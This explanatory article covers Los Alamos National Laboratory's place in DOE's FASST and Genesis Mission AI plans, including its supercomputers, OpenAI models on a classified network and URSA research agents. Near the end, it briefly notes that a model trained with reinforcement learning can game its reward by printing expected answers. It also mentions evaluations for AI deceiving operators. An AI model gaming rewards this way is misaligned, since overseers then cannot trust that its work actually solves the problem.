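# Los Alamos National Laboratory in the Department of Energy's frontier AI plans: FASST and the Genesis Mission

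## Los Alamos and the FASST proposal of 2024

Los Alamos National Laboratory, in northern New Mexico, designs and maintains nuclear weapons for the US Department of Energy (DOE). Scientists there built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the laboratory now also works on materials, biology, energy and computing. Since 2024 it has been part of two department-wide plans for artificial intelligence. DOE announced the first, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), in May 2024, but Congress never funded it as a programme. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, replaced it.

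DOE funds energy research and much of American physical science, and it is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. It does most of its research at 17 national laboratories, nearly all of them government sites run by contractors. Inside DOE, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) manages the weapons programme and oversees three of the laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts. Los Alamos also makes pits, the plutonium cores of the weapons. In its Laboratory Agenda for fiscal 2024, a yearly statement of priorities, Los Alamos listed twelve "critical outcomes", with pit production first and computing and AI third.

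### Why a weapons laboratory needs supercomputers

The United States last tested a nuclear device in September 1992. Until then, designers could check a change to a weapon by exploding one underground. Since then they have had to judge ageing weapons from the records of old tests, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and calculation. According to the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), the bill that would have established FASST, NNSA does this work through its Stockpile Stewardship Program, and the Advanced Simulation and Computing program within it supplies the classified and unclassified computing.

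A physics simulation uses equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy to calculate how an object changes over time. The program divides the object into small cells, gives each one a density, temperature, pressure and velocity, and calculates their values a tiny fraction of a second later. It then repeats the step, perhaps millions of times. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells, and the time step usually has to halve as well, so the amount of computation grows about sixteenfold. Small errors can also build up from step to step, which is why these programs mostly use high-precision arithmetic.

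To train a large AI model, a computer gives it examples, compares its predictions with the right answers, and adjusts its parameters (the model's internal numbers) to reduce the error. *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, a May 2024 slide deck by Rick Stevens, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago and one of the plan's architects, describes training on trillions of "tokens" (fragments of text or other data) over many weeks on a large machine. Answering a question with the trained model takes far less computing than training it, though the total climbs when many people use the model at once. Low-precision arithmetic is usually good enough for both stages. GPUs can run both simulations and AI, but a machine that is ideal for one is not necessarily ideal for the other.

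Simulations and AI models also fail in different ways. A simulation can be wrong because its equations or material data are wrong, but it has a physical basis for predicting cases nobody has observed. An AI model is most reliable on cases similar to its training data, and a country that no longer tests nuclear weapons gets no new data from such tests, the kind that matters most. Stevens reproduced an NNSA strategy for machine learning under which methods must work with sparse data and meet much tighter accuracy limits than those in industry or universities.

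Laboratories therefore tend to combine the two. They run a simulation many times, train an AI model on the results, and use that model, called a surrogate, as a fast stand-in. Earl Lawrence (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Mission*, showed how Los Alamos was trying this on shaped charges, explosives that drive metal into a penetrating jet. A surrogate for two-dimensional simulations helped choose which of the more computationally demanding three-dimensional simulations to run next. He also showed a model that predicts how and when a cracked material will fail. The team trained it on three of the four combinations of crack shape (X or T) and stress direction (horizontal or vertical), and it predicted the fourth well. This is encouraging, but the fourth combination was similar to the other three, and the example, which Lawrence called a simple simulation, is well short of modeling a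 warhead.

### What FASST would have built

Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST on 7 May 2024 at an AI exposition in Washington. He asked the audience to imagine a counterpart to ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". According to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*, Helena Fu, then director of DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, said the plan would take on problems that companies won't or can't invest in, including national security. Axios named modernising the nuclear stockpile as one possible first use.

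On 16 July the department followed with a roadmap that had four pillars. Its press release, *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science, Security* (2024), promised "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" and said that the government "must develop capabilities for this key technology".

The first part of FASST dealt with data. DOE's 34 user facilities, which are shared instruments such as X-ray sources and particle accelerators, produce enormous amounts of data, but little of it is in a form suited to training AI models. FASST would have gathered, cleaned and documented these records, including classified ones, and released what it safely could. The department called such data "AI-ready", a term to which Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, added "whatever that means" in his notes on the plan. The Senate bill was more detailed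 and provided for training databases, separate test data and rules for handling secrets, but it left DOE to set the standard for "AI-ready" data.

The second part of the proposal was computing, which included new energy-efficient supercomputers for AI, test beds for unfamiliar hardware, and both open and classified machines in facilities that DOE owned. That May, Stevens told DOE's scientific computing advisers that building the models could "completely consume" the two exascale computers of DOE's Office of Science, according to *'AI for Science' Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024), from FYI, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service. An exascale computer does at least a billion billion calculations a second. If the models took up both machines, other researchers would have needed new ones or gone without.

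The third pillar was the models, which DOE wanted to be safe, secure and trustworthy. Stevens's diagram shows two families of foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks), one for open science and one for national security, both trained on DOE and NNSA machines. The U.S. Senate bill gave the department three years to develop "best-in-class" models of both kinds. It counted any model with more than a trillion parameters as "frontier AI". The best commercial systems of the day were about that size; Stevens put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion. The bill also called for research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and a programme to assess dangerous abilities. These included helping to generate nuclear weapons information and deceiving a human operator. NNSA had already begun such work by testing companies' models under President Biden's 2023 executive order on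 AI.

The fourth pillar was applications, where teams would have adapted the big models to particular jobs, such as finding battery materials, running an electric grid or speeding up a simulation. Stevens sketched eleven candidate models, one of them for nuclear security, and thought each would take around 100 people to develop and evaluate. He wanted about 2,000 extra staff in all, and enough capacity for some 200,000 researchers to use the models every day.

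DOE justified doing this itself by pointing to a gap between government and industry. Stevens argued that American companies led the world in commercial AI, while the government was under-investing in AI outside commerce and defence. He did not expect the companies to close the gap for science. "They're interested in it; they can't afford to do it," he told the advisers. This was a forecast, and his own laboratory stood to gain from the programme. He added that officials who regulate AI would need expertise independent of the firms they regulate, and that DOE could supply it. Divyansh Kaushik, of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, welcomed FASST but told Axios that keeping all the classified models under DOE could give an adversary "a single point of attack".

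### The bill and the money

Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced their bill on 10 July 2024, six days before the roadmap came out. It would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. The bill would have required DOE to set up at least eight AI research centres at national laboratories, chosen by competition, and to give each at least $30 million a year for five to seven years. DOE would also have had to hire and train at least 500 researchers and spend a tenth of the money on education and training. Eight centres at the minimum rate would have taken another tenth, $240 million a year, so the bill left DOE to decide how to spend most of the money.

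For comparison, DOE had asked for $455 million for all its AI-related projects in fiscal 2025, which AIP's FYI reported as 53% more than it spent in 2023. Kaushik thought FASST would arguably need tens of billions over five years, more than the bill proposed.

An authorisation lets Congress spend up to a set sum, but a separate appropriation has to supply the money. The Senate energy committee approved the bill on 19 November. The text it reported two days later kept FASST, the eight centres and the 500 researchers but dropped the $2.4 billion a year and the minimum for each centre. The only money it still authorised was for an unrelated section on screening foreign visitors to the laboratories. AIP's FYI page for the bill, *Department of Energy AI Act*, lists no action after the committee vote, and the bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025. A related House bill, the *Department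 of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, had appeared only in September.

The Department of Energy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024), published on 12 September, invited comments from universities, AI developers, data-centre companies, investors and small businesses on how the 17 laboratories could provide a "national AI capability". Comments were due on 11 November. In December the department reopened the request until 17 February 2025, four weeks into the next presidency, citing "overwhelming public interest". It was still calling FASST a "proposed" initiative, seven months after Turk's announcement.

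Money was the main obstacle. Stevens had said in May that Biden's executive order gave DOE a mandate to pursue FASST's aims, but only with funds it already had. No new funds came, and on 21 January 2025 Los Alamos's director, Thom Mason, told a public meeting that the laboratory was "in the middle of a continuing resolution", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Budgets, AI, cows and space among topics covered in Los Alamos Lab* (2025). A continuing resolution is a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's level and generally bars them from starting new programmes. President Trump had revoked the executive order the day before the meeting, so DOE had also lost its mandate.

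### What Los Alamos offered and asked for

There is little public record of Los Alamos's part in FASST. The department's press release and requests for comment refer to the "17 national laboratories" collectively, as does the Senate bill. Los Alamos could have competed for one of the eight centres, and the bill was plainly referring to the weapons laboratories when it praised NNSA's data on nuclear deterrence as the foremost in the world, but it promised Los Alamos nothing by name. Officials drew their examples of success from other laboratories. Turk cited fusion research at Livermore, and the July release, as MeriTalk reported, cited a cancer drug from Livermore and a battery material from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. A Sandia scientist, Jennifer Gaudioso, told a Senate committee in June 2024 how DOE's data and supercomputers could shape future AI, according to Sandia National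 Laboratories' *Sandia scientist testifies how AI is helping with science innovation*.

Los Alamos's statements about AI from the same period do not mention FASST, though they cover many of the same topics. The laboratory's 2024 AI web page offered supercomputers, algorithms, an "unmatched trove of big data" and a skilled workforce. The laboratory also said there that dealing with frontier AI would depend on close partnerships with private companies, and that laboratories like Los Alamos exist "precisely for this kind of national initiative". The page reads like a bid for a role in something like FASST, but it contains no sum of money, project or request to Congress.

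The Laboratory Agenda for fiscal 2024 is more concrete. It made AI one of five "signature institutional commitments", areas for large discretionary investments over a few years. Los Alamos committed to developing generative models in two fields, chosen from nuclear security, biology, materials and manufacturing, and climate, and to testing them with its own experiments. It had already bought Venado, a supercomputer suited to AI. It also aimed to have a strategy by the end of 2024 for AI-assisted weapons simulations that would run "within a human learning cycle", presumably fast enough for a designer to learn from one run before planning the next.

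This plan was less ambitious than FASST. DOE proposed to train frontier-scale models on its own machines, whereas Los Alamos planned to tune existing general models with its own data. Lawrence, who led the resulting project, ArtIMis, explained in his slides that the laboratory needed expertise "to apply industry solutions and to solve problems they won't". He also called the testing and evaluation of AI a vital open problem for work as critical as the laboratory's. Los Alamos had begun some research in this area, and *DOE Scientists Talk Research Needs for AI Algorithm Security, Trustworthiness* (Rivers, 2024) described efforts there to harden AI algorithms against threats.

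The two plans did draw on the same report. *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* came out of workshops on AI that DOE's laboratories held in 2022, and it sorted the opportunities into six themes. The Senate bill required FASST's strategic plan to be consistent with that report. Los Alamos's Agenda cites it to justify the kind of model the laboratory meant to develop, and Lawrence's slides list the same six themes. So Los Alamos was working from the ideas behind FASST with its own discretionary money, whether or not Congress funded the programme.

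Los Alamos National Laboratory made a more direct appeal in August 2026, in the fact sheet *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026). It called for "sustained investment" in its capabilities and offered its "unique weapons testing data" for building frontier-class models. This later request is not evidence of what the laboratory sought in 2024. Its general pitch has changed little since then, however. On the current version of the web page, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Super Intelligence*, the sentences about supercomputers, data and private partners are almost word for word those of 2024, with "SI" in place of "AI". The page now links to the Genesis Mission as the national initiative.

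## Computers and commercial AI models at Los Alamos, 2024 to 2028

Los Alamos already had Venado, a supercomputer suited to AI, when DOE announced FASST in May 2024. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had built it with NVIDIA processors. Under FASST, DOE would have trained its own frontier models. Los Alamos instead used Venado to run a model from OpenAI, a private company, and has since ordered larger NVIDIA machines, partly to run more commercial models.

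### Venado

Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper "superchips", each of which joins a GPU to a CPU, the processor that runs most ordinary programs. Another 920 superchips contain only CPUs. When Los Alamos installed the machine in early 2024, the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, expected it to speed up the use of AI in national security and basic research, according to the laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos*.

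Venado's speed depends on the kind of arithmetic it is doing. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, times each machine as it solves a huge set of linear equations in high precision. The June 2026 list ranked Venado 26th in the world, at 98.5 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), down from 19th the previous August (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026). El Capitan, the Livermore laboratory's largest machine, came second with a score 18 times as high as Venado's.

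AI can use much lower precision, at which Venado's peak speed is higher. Data Center Dynamics' *Los Alamos National Laboratory unveils new Venado supercomputer* gave a reported peak of 10 exaflops (10,000 petaflops) for AI, but noted that the laboratory had not confirmed the machine's computing power. The figure is consistent with a June 2026 Los Alamos newsletter, *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission*, which rates a Hopper GPU at 4 petaflops for 8-bit numbers. At that rate, Venado's 2,560 GPUs would reach 10.2 exaflops. This is an upper limit because it assumes that every GPU is always busy and that the chips can skip many multiplications involving zeros.

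Venado spent its first year on unclassified research, including work on materials, disease treatment and the resilience of the electric grid. Mark Chadwick, the associate director in charge of computing, said in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) that the laboratory had always planned to move it to a classified network. He attributed the speed of the move to the pace of innovation in AI. Scientists doing open research therefore lost the use of the laboratory's newest AI machine after about a year.

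### OpenAI's models on a classified network

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced a partnership with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on 30 January 2025. They had already worked together on AI safety and on assessing the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI now planned to deploy its latest "o-series" models on Venado with help from Microsoft, then its largest investor. The o-series models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. Venado would move to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it.

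Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by 28 August the machine had moved and was running o3, a successor to o1. Mason called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer of this kind.

In January the laboratory had listed many possible benefits, from new treatments for disease to a safer power grid. By August its list was shorter and closer to its main job. It included the ageing of plutonium and "effective guardrails against biological threats". The plutonium in a weapon's pit decays slowly, which damages its crystal structure and leaves helium inside, and designers need to know how long a pit will last. The laboratory did not explain the phrase about guardrails, which may include safeguards to stop AI models from helping someone make a dangerous pathogen. Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting administrator, described more routine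 uses of AI in the weapons programme: analysing diagnostic data, planning experiments and running facilities.

Most customers use a commercial model over the internet, sending questions to the developer's data centre, which runs the model and returns answers. A laboratory cannot do this with secret data because its classified network has no connection to the public internet. Venado therefore needs its own copy of the model's parameters and the software to run it, and its GPUs produce the answers.

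Under this arrangement, OpenAI has to trust the laboratory with the model's parameters, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. OpenAI cannot replace the model remotely, so someone has to bring each new version inside and get it through security checks. It also cannot monitor use over the internet to catch misuse or faults, as a developer normally can, so the laboratory presumably has to do more of that work. Los Alamos did not say in either announcement who updates the model, who can read the prompts or what the service costs.

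Updating matters because commercial models go out of date quickly. Los Alamos described o3 in August 2025 as OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. A model that is new when the laboratory starts preparing it for a classified network may be a generation old by the time weapons scientists can use it. OpenAI is the only model developer Los Alamos named in the two announcements, but the laboratory did not call the arrangement exclusive.

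Outsiders cannot easily judge how much o3 has helped, partly because much of the work it was brought in for is secret. The "scientific breakthroughs" that Los Alamos credited to Venado came from the computer's first year of operation, which was mostly before the OpenAI agreement and entirely before the August announcement, so they are evidence for the value of the computer rather than o3.

More is publicly known about the software that Los Alamos puts around such models. Its Universal Research and Scientific Agent (URSA) is a set of AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. They can suggest a hypothesis, choose a tool, start a simulation, analyse the output and decide what to try next. In June 2026, NVIDIA said that URSA was running on Venado and would soon come to the laboratory's next machines. An agent may query a model many times during one task,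 and it needs ordinary processors to run the simulations in between. This helps explain why Los Alamos is buying both new GPUs and large numbers of new CPUs.

### The machines on order

On 28 October 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that HPE and NVIDIA would supply two more supercomputers. Mission will do classified work and replace Crossroads, the laboratory's current machine for weapons simulations. Vision will take over Venado's former role in unclassified science. A third machine, Veritas, appeared in the plans in 2026. It will serve Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), the share of the budget that a national laboratory may spend on research it chooses. By then the laboratory had also named Mission's first part Starlight.

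| Machine | Purpose | Date given in October 2025 | Dates given in June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Classified weapons simulation and AI | Operational in 2027 | Main delivery September 2027; classified production March 2028 |
| Starlight (part of Mission) | Running frontier AI models; some simulations | None | Delivery November 2026 |
| Vision | Unclassified science and AI | Operational in 2027 | Full deployment, with Mission, in "2027 and 2028" |
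| Veritas | LDRD research; trying out technology for the larger machines | None | Arrival alongside Mission and Vision |

In the October announcement, Los Alamos said it expected to pay for Mission and Vision from "anticipated future funding", which Congress still had to appropriate. It did not give a price. The laboratory's own Institutional Computing programme is to deploy Veritas. When Los Alamos described Veritas in July 2026, it did not say that the machine depended on future appropriations.

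The dates have since slipped slightly. In October 2025 the laboratory expected Mission to be operational in 2027 and to run only classified work. Under the June 2026 schedule, most of the machine arrives in September 2027 and needs another six months before it can start classified work. Vision's delay is harder to measure because the laboratory and NNSA (2026) both gave a single range of years for the two machines in July. In August 2025 Los Alamos planned to install an AI machine for basic science in 2026. If that was Vision, researchers doing open science will have waited at least a year longer than the laboratory first intended.

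Starlight was due in November 2026, but as of early December there was no public report that it had arrived. Los Alamos has reported a much smaller delivery, an NVIDIA CPU for early tests. A set of test systems should follow between January and March 2027, so programmers can prepare their software before the rest of Mission arrives.

### Why Mission has three parts

Los Alamos National Laboratory divided Mission into three sections because its programs have very different computing needs. The largest weapons simulations will run on Ranger, a section with only CPUs. These simulations access memory irregularly and follow different branches of code for different materials and physical processes. GPUs handle this kind of work badly because they work best when repeating one operation over regular blocks of numbers. The laboratory expects each unit of Ranger to be more than three times as fast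 as its equivalent in Crossroads, with little change to the programs.

Sandstone, the second section, has NVIDIA's new Rubin GPUs in groups of four. It will run medium-sized simulations and train AI models, including some with more than 500 billion parameters. That is large for a model a laboratory trains itself, but the Senate's FASST bill had set the threshold for "frontier AI" at a trillion parameters, and Los Alamos uses "frontier" mainly for the models it will run on Starlight. The design suits a laboratory that trains specialised models and gets its most capable general ones from companies, as it did with o3, though it does not prevent Los Alamos from training larger models.

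Starlight has the same GPUs as Sandstone but connects them in groups of 72, because large models have to be split across several GPUs. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. It would need at least eleven Hopper GPUs, which have 96 gigabytes of memory each, or four Rubin GPUs, which have 280, plus room for the conversations in progress. GPUs that share a model have to exchange intermediate results for every fragment of text they produce, so slow connections leave them idle. The 72 GPUs in a Starlight group have about 20,000 gigabytes of memory in total and can exchange data about ten times as fast as they could over the network of a conventional design.

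Los Alamos developed these designs through codesign, in which a laboratory and its suppliers fit the hardware to the laboratory's own programs. It began the present effort in 2014 with several chip and computer companies, including NVIDIA and Cray, which HPE later bought. The laboratory measures where its programs lose time, works with the supplier to compare possible designs, and tests early versions of the chips. The companies then make what the laboratory calls "modest but highly impactful" changes to products that they also sell elsewhere. Galen Shipman, the laboratory's chief architect for these systems, said in its *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) that the work had concentrated on "largely unmet needs", above all faster memory access for each processor core.

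This gives a government customer a way to influence an industry that now builds mainly for AI companies. Los Alamos could not afford to develop a leading processor alone, and NVIDIA has little commercial reason to design one around nuclear weapons programs. In the laboratory's early tests, NVIDIA's new Vera CPU ran Branson, an open-source program that simulates heat transfer, over three times as fast as the CPUs in Crossroads, and ran URSA's workloads seven times as fast. But NVIDIA published both results, and neither test used a full weapons simulation.

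Officials have made larger claims for the complete machines. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, said they would cut the time needed for discovery "from months to minutes". The laboratory's technical newsletter gave the reduction as "months to days".

### How much AI capacity Starlight would add

Ben Santos, who directs the laboratory's supercomputing platforms programme, said in July 2026 that each Rubin GPU was designed for over 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's Hopper GPUs. At exactly 12 times, about 213 Rubin GPUs would match the AI performance of all 2,560 Hopper GPUs in Venado.

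Starlight has two racks, but the laboratory's description leaves some doubt about whether they hold 72 GPUs each or 72 in total. If each holds 72, Starlight's 144 GPUs would do the work of 144 × 12 = 1,728 Hopper GPUs, or about two thirds of Venado's capacity. If they hold 72 in total, Starlight would provide about one third of Venado's capacity.

These are design figures, and as of June 2026 Los Alamos had tested the Vera CPU but not the Rubin GPU. The multiple of 12 applies to one kind of work, and the newsletter's other figures for the two chips give quite different multiples. The last column below assumes 144 GPUs in Starlight.

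| Measure | Hopper GPU | Rubin GPU | Gain per GPU | Starlight as a share of Venado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running AI models | Baseline | 10 to 15 times baseline | 10 to 15 times | 56% to 84% |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 4 petaflops | 35 petaflops | About 9 times | 49% |
| Speed of memory | 4 to 5 terabytes a second | 22 terabytes a second | About 5 times | 25% to 31% |
| Size of memory | 96 gigabytes | 280 gigabytes | About 3 times | 16% |

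Which row matters more depends on how people use the machine. To produce each new fragment of text, a GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory. With one user, it spends most of its time reading, so memory speed sets the limit, but when many people use it at once, each read serves all their questions and arithmetic speed matters more. The gain for running AI models is larger than that of any single component, presumably because it also includes faster connections between GPUs or arithmetic of even lower precision.

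Even on the lower estimates, two racks would do much of the work of a machine that was among the world's twenty fastest in 2025. Starlight would also supplement Venado, since Los Alamos plans for Mission to replace Crossroads, not Venado.

### Lux, the first Genesis Mission machine

The first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, Lux, is at a different laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee. It went live in November 2026, for uses that range from nuclear fusion to weather prediction (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). Its GPUs come from AMD, NVIDIA's main rival. Lux is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and DOE (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*), and it entered November's TOP500 at number 14. The machine ranked 14th in June scored 208 petaflops, so Lux is probably at least twice as fast as Venado on the ranking's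 high-precision test.

Williams has also connected the Los Alamos machines with the Genesis Mission, which he said in July 2026 "calls for exactly these kinds of partnerships" with HPE and NVIDIA. But Los Alamos had announced the two machines, Mission and Vision, nearly four weeks before President Trump signed the order that created the Genesis Mission.

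## The Genesis Mission and the laboratory's share of it, November 2025 to December 2026

The FASST bill lapsed in January 2025. On 24 November that year, President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order. Such an order needs no vote in Congress, but it cannot provide new money. He compared the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, for which the US Army founded Los Alamos in 1943.

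### The order and its leaders

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), puts the energy secretary, Chris Wright, in charge of the programme within DOE. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies. Wright chose Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, as director.

The order gave Wright 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify computers the programme could use, and 120 days to choose its first datasets and models. By day 270 (21 August 2026), he had to try to demonstrate a working version of a shared AI platform on at least one challenge. He also has to report to the president every year. DOE published a list of 26 challenges on 12 February 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). By November it had also unveiled the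 platform (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

The programme's best-known goal, to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, comes from DOE's announcement, not from the order issued the same day. Los Alamos republished the announcement with its own comments in *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

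Officials have given different answers on how to measure progress. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Gil told a House committee he would look at computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and how many scientists use them. Most of these are inputs, and DOE could double its computing capacity without doubling its discoveries. Wright's suggestions in June 2026 were closer to the goal. *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing* (Zhang, 2026) reports that they included the speed of drug discovery and getting $2 trillion worth of research for $1 trillion.

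### How the parts fit together

DOE is building the American Science and Security Platform to give researchers access to its supercomputers, data, AI models and robotic laboratories through one system. Four national laboratories are sharing $40 million to develop the American Science Cloud, which will store and distribute the data and models. Argonne received $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which will build models for several fields of science and engineering.

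Suppose a metallurgist wants an alloy that withstands radiation. She could find past measurements in the cloud and use one of the consortium's models to pick promising mixtures. An AI agent could then simulate the best of them on a supercomputer and send a few to a robotic laboratory for testing. The results would go back into the data and improve the next round of predictions. Gil calls this a "closed-loop system".

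Like FASST, the Genesis plan begins by cleaning up DOE's scientific data, then adds computers, models and applications. But under FASST, DOE would have trained frontier-scale models on its own machines, while the Genesis order calls for models specialised in particular sciences and includes cloud computing and industry partners' resources. The order does not create the research centres in the Senate's FASST bill or require DOE to hire 500 researchers. It has detailed rules on cybersecurity and the vetting of users, but no equivalent of the bill's programme to assess dangerous abilities in AI models.

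The 26 challenges range from fusion energy to faster construction of buildings. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that DOE had drawn most of them from projects already under way at its laboratories. That probably helped the department produce the list quickly, but it also means some of the programme is existing work under a new name. IFP urged DOE to choose fewer priorities, noting that the Manhattan Project had one goal.

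### Agreements with companies

In December 2025 DOE announced initial agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA. The agreements are memorandums of understanding, which record an intention to cooperate and do not usually oblige anyone to spend money. In 2026 DOE added a consortium, whose members, according to IFP, are expected to contribute computing power, AI use, expertise or other help. In return, IFP says, DOE offers them access to its data, staff and facilities.

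Counts of the consortium's members vary widely. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reported more than 340 members in July, including 157 companies and 142 universities. Wilkinson reported about 40 participating organisations that month and about 70 in November. The lower figures may exclude members that have not yet pledged anything.

By November, Wilkinson put industry's commitments at $2.5 billion in computing, access to models, tokens (the units in which developers usually charge for AI use) and other help. Microsoft, for example, promised $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years, and $20 million in engineering and other support, according to Burt. Companies set the prices of their own services, so the $2.5 billion in pledges is probably worth less to DOE than the same amount in cash.

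Los Alamos was working with OpenAI before the Genesis agreements. OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado three months before Trump signed the Genesis Mission order.

### What Los Alamos brings

When DOE launched the programme, Los Alamos director Thom Mason said the laboratory had "the workforce, computing capabilities and unique data to support" it, and mentioned the laboratory's long-standing partnerships with industry.

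The fact sheet in which Los Alamos National Laboratory called for a national AI initiative gives more detail, although it does not mention the Genesis Mission. The laboratory has a National Security AI Office to coordinate its work. It wants money to speed up the design, testing and production of weapons, detect nuclear, biological and cyber threats, check the reliability and security of AI systems, and obtain its next supercomputers, but the sheet does not give an amount. The listed contact is an adviser in the laboratory's government affairs office, so Congress was probably one of the intended readers.

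Los Alamos also has its own AI software. In the ArtIMis project, its scientists adapted AI to the laboratory's data, and that work produced the models of shaped charges and cracking materials. URSA, the set of research agents that runs on Venado, covers more of the research process. According to the Department of Energy, scientists can combine URSA's agents in different ways, and some of the agents search the scientific literature or the web.

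One of URSA's first uses was to design capsules for inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other drivers crush a small capsule of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse. The designer has to choose the thickness of the capsule's layers, among other things. A thin shell accelerates more easily but is more likely to break up before the fuel ignites. An agent can propose a design, simulate it and revise it based on the energy released.

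DOE says URSA has also helped to discover materials, but gives no measurements for either use. An ordinary optimisation program can search for a better capsule too, so it is hard to tell how much the agent adds without comparing how many simulations each method needs to reach the same energy. Still, DOE has adapted URSA for the Genesis platform, and this is the clearest example of Los Alamos contributing something that researchers elsewhere can use.

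### The nuclear weapons challenges

Three of the 26 titles in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* contain the word "deterrence". They cover new materials for nuclear weapons, closer links between weapons design and production, and tracing nuclear or radiological material to its source. NEI Magazine also counted three challenges on weapons and deterrence, and seven on civil nuclear work. Several other challenges are closely related, including one on safeguarding nuclear materials.

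The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described NNSA's role in more detail. The agency will use AI to automate the testing and approval of new weapons materials. It will also train models to trace debris from a nuclear explosion, which could help identify an attacker. For another challenge, NNSA and the Department of War will use AI agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of weapon parts, including large metal castings.

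These descriptions don't specify how NNSA's work is divided among the laboratories. Linking design and production would be hard without Los Alamos, which designs warheads and makes their plutonium pits. Its fact sheet also includes a request for money to speed up both. Gil said in July that NNSA would combine the shared AI infrastructure with research for its own mission, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Gil* (2026). Much of that research will presumably be secret, and Los Alamos's part in it may be larger than the public record suggests.

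Weapons research does not fit Gil's idea of a good problem for AI very well. In February he said the best candidates have "good data scaling laws", meaning that a model keeps improving as it grows and trains on more data. The supply of nuclear test data cannot grow while the United States does not test. Los Alamos can produce more data by simulation, but a model trained on that data will also learn the simulation's errors.

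### The awards

DOE announced the first 278 projects from its main Genesis competition on 22 July 2026. Gil had told Axios that the department received more than 5,000 proposals (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*), so about one in 18 succeeded. Los Alamos leads seven projects and has joined 19 led by others (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Department of Energy Genesis Mission funding awarded to seven Los Alamos projects*, 2026), which together make up nearly a tenth of the total. Sandia appears to lead six, based on the combined figure of 13 for the two laboratories in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026).

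The laboratory's announcement gives the titles of the seven projects but doesn't describe their methods. None of the titles mentions nuclear weapons. Two projects deal with rock fractures and underground energy, one with oceans, ice and water supplies, and one with designing computer hardware and software together. The other three titles refer to familiar problems and techniques.

One team will predict how long metals last in a fusion plant. Hot metal slowly stretches under a steady load, which engineers call creep, and repeated heating and cooling causes fatigue cracks. A common rule adds the share of a part's life used up by creep to the share used up by fatigue, and predicts failure when the total reaches 1. If a part has been through 500 of the 1,000 cycles it could survive and 2,000 of its 10,000 hours under load, the total is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. But creep and fatigue can make each other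 worse, so some metals fail well below 1. An AI model could learn the combined effect from test records, but neutrons from fusion also damage the metal, and scientists have little data on all three kinds of damage together.

**Scientific programming.** A second project will use reinforcement learning to train an AI model to turn a scientific problem into a working program. The model writes many programs, a computer runs and scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like the high-scoring ones. The project's title refers to rewards based on measurement, which could mean a program's speed, its accuracy or its agreement with an experiment. The choice of measurement matters because a model can learn to score well without solving the problem, for example by writing a program that prints the expected answer.

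Before a reactor operator can use a new nuclear fuel, the fuel's developer has to show regulators how it behaves under radiation, and the tests can take years. In a closed loop, an AI model predicts the fuel's behaviour, selects the experiment that would most reduce the uncertainty in its predictions, and updates them with the result. This could cut the number of tests, though regulators would still have to decide how much evidence from a model to accept.

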